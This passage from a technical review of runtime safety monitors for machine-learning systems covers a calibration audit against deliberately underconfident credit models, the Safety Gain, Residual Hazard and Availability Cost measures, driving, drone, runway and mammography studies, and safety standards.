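and each other class gets $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. For a loan model with two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. The model still predicts the right class, but a confidence threshold of 0.8 would reject nearly everyone in the group.

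Rabanser and colleagues tried this on credit data, targeting people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. This group made up about 2% of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, so auditors who checked only overall accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

The manipulation shows up in the model's calibration, because the model is right far more often than its stated probabilities imply. The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, runs the model on a reference dataset, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. On the credit data, the manipulation raised the average calibration error from 0.009 to 0.029, and the error reached 0.11 in the bin that contained the targeted applicants. An auditor who allowed a gap of at most 0.1 in any bin would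 have flagged the model.

A lender could give the auditor false probabilities, and even an honest lender might not want to reveal its model. The audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the results came from its model without disclosing anything else about it. The proof takes 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model, so 10,000 cases take a little over an hour. For a large image network that estimates age from faces, it takes about 333 seconds per image, or more than five weeks for 10,000 images.

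The audit works only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group, and an auditor may not know which group that is. Failing the audit doesn't prove intent, since ordinary training can also produce a badly calibrated model. Because the audit averages over everyone in a bin, a lender could in principle hide one group's underconfidence behind another group's overconfidence, as the errors at dusk and in daylight cancelled out in the earlier example.

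Rabanser and colleagues also assume that the system rejects predictions based on softmax confidence. If a separate monitor, such as one trained on losses, rejected them instead, an operator could bias the monitor and leave the base model perfectly calibrated. The auditor would then have to test the monitor's decisions too.

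## Does rejection make the whole system safer?

Rejection makes a system safer only if the errors it stops would have done more harm than the rejections do, but most tests of monitors measure neither kind of harm.

An error rate gives every mistake equal weight, although some hardly matter. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that misreading a 30 limit as a 20 limit puts a car in far less danger than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit.

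False rejections can also cause accidents. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, camera-based systems often respond to an alarm by handing control to a driver or braking hard. The driver may not react in time, and hard braking can be dangerous on a motorway.

Suppose a base model makes 100 errors in 100,000 predictions, and each accepted error has a 2% chance of causing a crash. Without a monitor, there are about 2 crashes. A monitor that catches 80 of the errors and falsely rejects 5% of the correct predictions lowers the selective risk from 0.1% to 0.02%. But if every rejection triggers an emergency stop, there are also 5,075 stops. If each stop has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, the stops cause about 5.1 crashes and the 20 accepted errors cause 0.4. The total number of crashes rises from about 2 to about 5.5.

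The result depends on how often the base model is wrong. If the model made 10,000 errors instead of 100, the same monitor would cut crashes from 200 to about 53. A test with a weak base model can therefore make a monitor look useful even if it would do harm in a finished product.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that include what happens after a prediction. Let $R^S(x)$ be the safety return, the total safety score that the system collects after its prediction for input $x$, and let $R^M(x)$ be the mission return, which measures its progress on the task. The subscript $f$ stands for the base model alone, $(f,m)$ for the base model with its monitor, and $f^*$ for a perfect model. Averaged over all inputs, the measures are

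$$\text{Safety Gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\big]$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\big]$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\big]$$

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total hazard of the base model without a monitor. Safety Gain is negative when rejections cause more harm than they prevent, as in the example with 5.5 crashes.

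Engineers have to choose the scores, and the simplest choice gives a safety return of 0 to an accepted error and 1 to everything else. Residual Hazard is then the remaining error rate, and Safety Gain is the share of all inputs that are errors the monitor catches. If the mission return is 0 for a false rejection and 1 otherwise, Availability Cost is the share of all inputs that the monitor falsely rejects. With these scores, the loss-based traffic-sign monitor had a Safety Gain of 7.4% and an Availability Cost of 37.3%, compared with 7.2% and 7.6% for the confidence threshold. Safety Gain can never be negative under this scoring, because every rejection is counted as harmless.

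### How the measure changes the verdict

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car stops if its object detector finds a person in a danger zone ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the image loses contrast or an object appears too suddenly to be plausible. The team ran this scene 53 times with different faults in the camera image, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

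The other example is a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A model labels each pixel of an aerial image and proposes circular landing zones without roads or buildings. The monitor checks these zones at a higher resolution and rejects any that contain a forbidden pixel. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 420 images, most of them artificially degraded.

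The team judged each monitor by the number of errors the model made and by the outcome for the whole system. The last column shows Safety Gain as a share of the total hazard. Availability Cost does not apply to the drone because it has already abandoned its mission.

| Test | What counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
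| Driving | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone | Unsafe zones accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | – | 81% |
| Drone | Safety of the final landing spot | 0.108 | 0.212 | – | 34% |

The driving monitor prevented only half of the accidents, about four out of eight, and reduced driving time by 80%, even though it caught three quarters of the detection errors and falsely rejected only 6.5% of the frames. Because a single alarm ended the run, even a small chance of a false alarm on each frame could make an early stop likely. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 89% of 220-frame runs would stop early.

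This simulation overstates the disruption caused by a false alarm, because a real car could drive on after stopping. It also understates the danger of false alarms, which could never cause an accident in the simulation because the car stopped instantly and only collisions with the pedestrian counted.

The drone test includes the danger of false rejections. If the monitor rejects a good landing zone, the drone may have to use a worse one or come down by parachute over a road. The Safety Gain was negative for some images.

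### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent use of these measures in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their base model is a small object detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a box where there was no runway, or placed the box too inaccurately. The detector made errors on 20.2% of the test images.

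They combined three monitors, each of which looks for a different kind of problem:

- **Operating-range check.** This compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the range for which the engineers designed the system. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, for example, and must not roll by more than 10 degrees.
- **Image check.** This measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejects images with values that were extremely rare in the training data.
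- **Feature check.** This applies the Outside-the-Box method to the detector's last internal layer and rejects detections with unfamiliar features.

The table shows their results as percentages of all test images. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Images rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
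| Operating range | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating range + image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| Operating range + feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| Image + feature | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

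The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and caught nearly half of the errors, mostly because they rejected so many images. They caught errors on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. The accepted predictions were wrong 17.7% of the time, only slightly less often than without any monitor. Used alone, the operating-range and image checks were barely better than random rejection. The feature check was more selective, discarding 1.7 correct predictions for each error caught, while the other two discarded more than three.

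Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7%. Three monitors that caught errors independently would have reached about 10.2%, so the actual overlap is roughly what chance would produce.

Engineers still have two reasons to use the operating-range check. They may have little evidence of how a detector performs outside its intended range, even if it does well on a few test images there. They can also verify a fixed rule about position and attitude much more easily than a neural network. But these reasons concern what engineers can justify, and the test gives little sign that the check picks out wrong predictions.

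The team also altered the test images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness, each at three levels. Under the weakest noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of the images, and the image check caught all of these errors by rejecting 99.8% of the images. Under a medium level of frosted blur, the check rejected 19.4% of the images but caught only 16% of the errors, slightly fewer than rejecting the same share at random would catch.

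The feature check did even worse under the strongest noise, where the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The check rejected 46% of the correct predictions and only 6% of the wrong ones, probably because it examines the features of detected runways and has nothing to examine when the detector finds none.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct predictions to be used in safety-critical systems. They also calculate Safety Gain over images rather than landings, and they assume that a rejected image does no harm, although a pilot who loses guidance close to the ground may have little time to respond. They did not test whether a stricter confidence threshold on the detector would have worked as well.

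### Alarms before simulated crashes

A driving simulator can show whether a monitor raises an alarm before a crash. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with SelfOracle, a monitor that watches the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder on the camera images. They fitted a gamma distribution to the losses from normal driving. If $F$ is its cumulative distribution and $\epsilon$ the false-alarm rate the engineer will accept, the threshold is

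$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

Three driving networks each drove on three tracks, in sunshine and in changing light, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before a crash or lane departure. With $\epsilon$ set to 5%, the best-detecting version of SelfOracle caught 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It also raised 1,027 false alarms in the altered conditions, flagging 11.9% of the safe windows.

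In normal sunshine, the monitor flagged 4.6% of the windows, roughly one false alarm per minute of driving. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1% reduced false alarms in sunshine to about one every 25 minutes, but the monitor then caught only 56% of the failures.

SelfOracle worked almost as well six seconds before a failure as it did closer to the failure. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be because the tracks had bad weather throughout. The monitor may have detected the weather rather than the approaching crash.

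*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with two other kinds of monitor. One kind measures how much several steering predictions from an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout disagree. The other, ThirdEye, uses maps of where the network's attention falls. The test covered 265 failures, some caused by bad weather and others by deliberately flawed driving networks in sunshine. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

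| Monitor | Failures caught, 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Precision, 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 71% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

Earlier work suggests that three seconds of warning is enough to avoid a failure at the simulator's speed of 30 mph. An ensemble of five takes only 2.5 milliseconds per image, so computation would not make the warning late.

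These figures are probably better than a car would achieve on the road. Grewal and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold using the same data on which they report results. Failures were also far more common than in ordinary traffic, which raises precision. The ensembles' threshold was meant to give false alarms in 0.1% of normal one-second windows, which would mean 3.6 false alarms per hour.

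The team took the recorded failures from earlier work but trained new networks for the ensembles, so the networks that disagreed were not the flawed ones that had driven off the road. They may have disagreed because the car was in an unusual position, close to the edge of its lane. This is still a useful warning, but it is different from detecting that a driving network is about to make a mistake.

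In both studies, the researchers scored alarms on recorded drives, and no alarm slowed a car. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes the SelfOracle test as a comparison of the same drives with and without the monitor, but the SelfOracle paper leaves that comparison to future work. The survey also reports a simulation by Cofer and colleagues in which the system acted on alarms. Their monitor for a taxiing aircraft prevented every runway departure that the neural network would have caused in the test data.

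### Predicting when a system will break a safety rule

A monitor can also ignore the base model's errors and predict whether the system will break a safety rule. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used the rule that a car must stay at least a distance $c$ from every obstacle. From the car's last five positions, speeds and headings, a network predicts the next five. The safety margin is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle, minus the required distance:

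$$\hat\rho_t = \min_{t',\,i}\; d\big(\text{car}_{t'},\, \text{obstacle}_i\big) - c$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $\hat\rho_t$ is below an allowance $C_t$ for prediction errors. It sets $C_t$ from its own past errors, so that a share $\delta_t$ of them would have exceeded it. After each step it adjusts that share:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With a target $\delta$ of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, each miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Lowering $\delta_t$ makes the monitor more cautious. Nine successes balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% even if conditions change. Lin and colleagues also retrain the predictor on situations where its errors were large.

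The experiments tested the monitor on a small simulated car in a corridor and on a race car among other vehicles. The table compares the full method with an alarm based on the plain prediction. Recall is the share of rule violations caught. The longest possible warning was five time steps.

| Condition | Method | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, five distance readings missing | Plain prediction | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
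| Corridor, five distance readings missing | Full method | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Corridor, noisy distance readings | Plain prediction | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| Corridor, noisy distance readings | Full method | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Race track, up to five other vehicles | Plain prediction | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Race track, up to five other vehicles | Full method | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

This target reflects safety more closely than a count of wrong predictions, because an error that doesn't bring the car near an obstacle causes no alarm. But Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the car's state and every obstacle. In the corridor test, only the controller received faulty distance readings. A real car would often have to get obstacle positions from the same kind of perception model that the monitor is supposed to check.

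The guarantee is also limited because it covers only the average over time and becomes tight only in long runs. After 200 steps, the length of the longest corridor run, it ensures that the allowance was large enough on at least 79.5% of steps. Even the long-run miss rate of 10% would be far too high if each miss could lead to a collision.

### Mammography screening

Breast cancer screening provides evidence from real patients. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and an AI score can help decide how much human attention each mammogram gets.

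PRAIM, an observational study that Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software, which marked some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

The programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. It recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without it. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the study did not test whether the AI could safely replace a reader.

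The alert probably accounts for much of the gain. It led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the AI group, or 0.8 per 1,000, though the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. With the alert, the AI checks the radiologist, which is the reverse of a monitor that rejects AI predictions. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so differences between the groups could also explain part of the result, although the researchers adjusted for several of them.

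The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also showed the radiologists its scores and marked suspicious areas.

| MASAI | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
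| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The last row comes from the MASAI team's results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. These interval cancers are the most relevant to safety because they include cancers that screening missed. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

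Routing by score explains the 44% reduction in readings, since most women had one reader instead of two. It is unlikely to explain the additional cancers detected, because removing a reader does not by itself help find cancer. Radiologists more likely found them because they saw the scores and marks. To separate the two effects, a trial would need another group in which the score determined the number of readers but the radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

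MASAI therefore supports using a score to decide between one reader and two when the readers also get help from the AI. It does not show that a system can accept a prediction without any reader, which most monitors in this field are designed to allow.

### Standards for runtime monitors

Safety standards call for monitoring but give less guidance on how to prove that it helps. In their work on motor control, Scholz and colleagues summarise ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety measures during operation, with an emphasis that manufacturers should monitor an AI system's performance after release and manage changes in its input data. Manufacturers must reassess the safety assumptions when they update the model, and they need an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe.

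Their account includes no requirement to show that adding a monitor makes accidents rarer. An assurance argument that relies on a monitor would still need evidence that the monitor works, but the manufacturer has to decide what kind of evidence is enough. The older standard ISO 26262 is stricter about hardware. For the most dangerous functions, it sets a maximum failure rate and a minimum share of faults that safety mechanisms must cover. For software, it prescribes development and testing methods instead of a failure rate.

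Dario and colleagues report that the European aviation safety agency, EASA, expects developers to define the conditions under which an AI component may operate and stresses the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. They describe no requirement to prove a safety benefit in European aviation either. This matters because, in their own results, the operating-range and image checks follow the direction of the guidance, yet the predictions these checks accepted were hardly more reliable than before.

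### Which evidence says most about safety?

Randomised trials that measure harm provide the strongest evidence. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in the system they use, and researchers can follow up the cases that the system accepted. MASAI is such a trial, though it tested routing and other functions together.

Observational studies in normal use, such as PRAIM, rank next. They include real staff, patients and delays, but the groups they compare may differ in other ways. PRAIM measured recalls and cancers found, which are only indirect measures of harm.

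Simulations in which the monitor controls the system can replay the same scene with and without the monitor. This shows cause and effect more clearly than an observational study does, but only for the dangers that the designers included. Guerin and colleagues' braking test left out an important one, since no other vehicle could hit the stopped car.

Recorded drives, like those used to test SelfOracle and the ensembles, can show whether an alarm comes early enough, but not whether acting on it would have prevented the crash or caused another.

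Tests on labelled images provide the weakest evidence about safety, because they show only which predictions were wrong. The traffic-sign and clothing experiments on loss-based monitoring are tests of this kind, and so is the runway study, although it uses the term Safety Gain.

Trials that count car or aircraft accidents are difficult because accidents are rare. If two equal fleets had 10 and 20 crashes, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 10% of the time. Engineers can measure false rejections much sooner, because even a good monitor produces many. A fleet could run a new monitor without letting it control the cars and record each time it would have intervened. Engineers could then replay those moments in a simulator with other traffic to estimate how many stops would have caused a collision.
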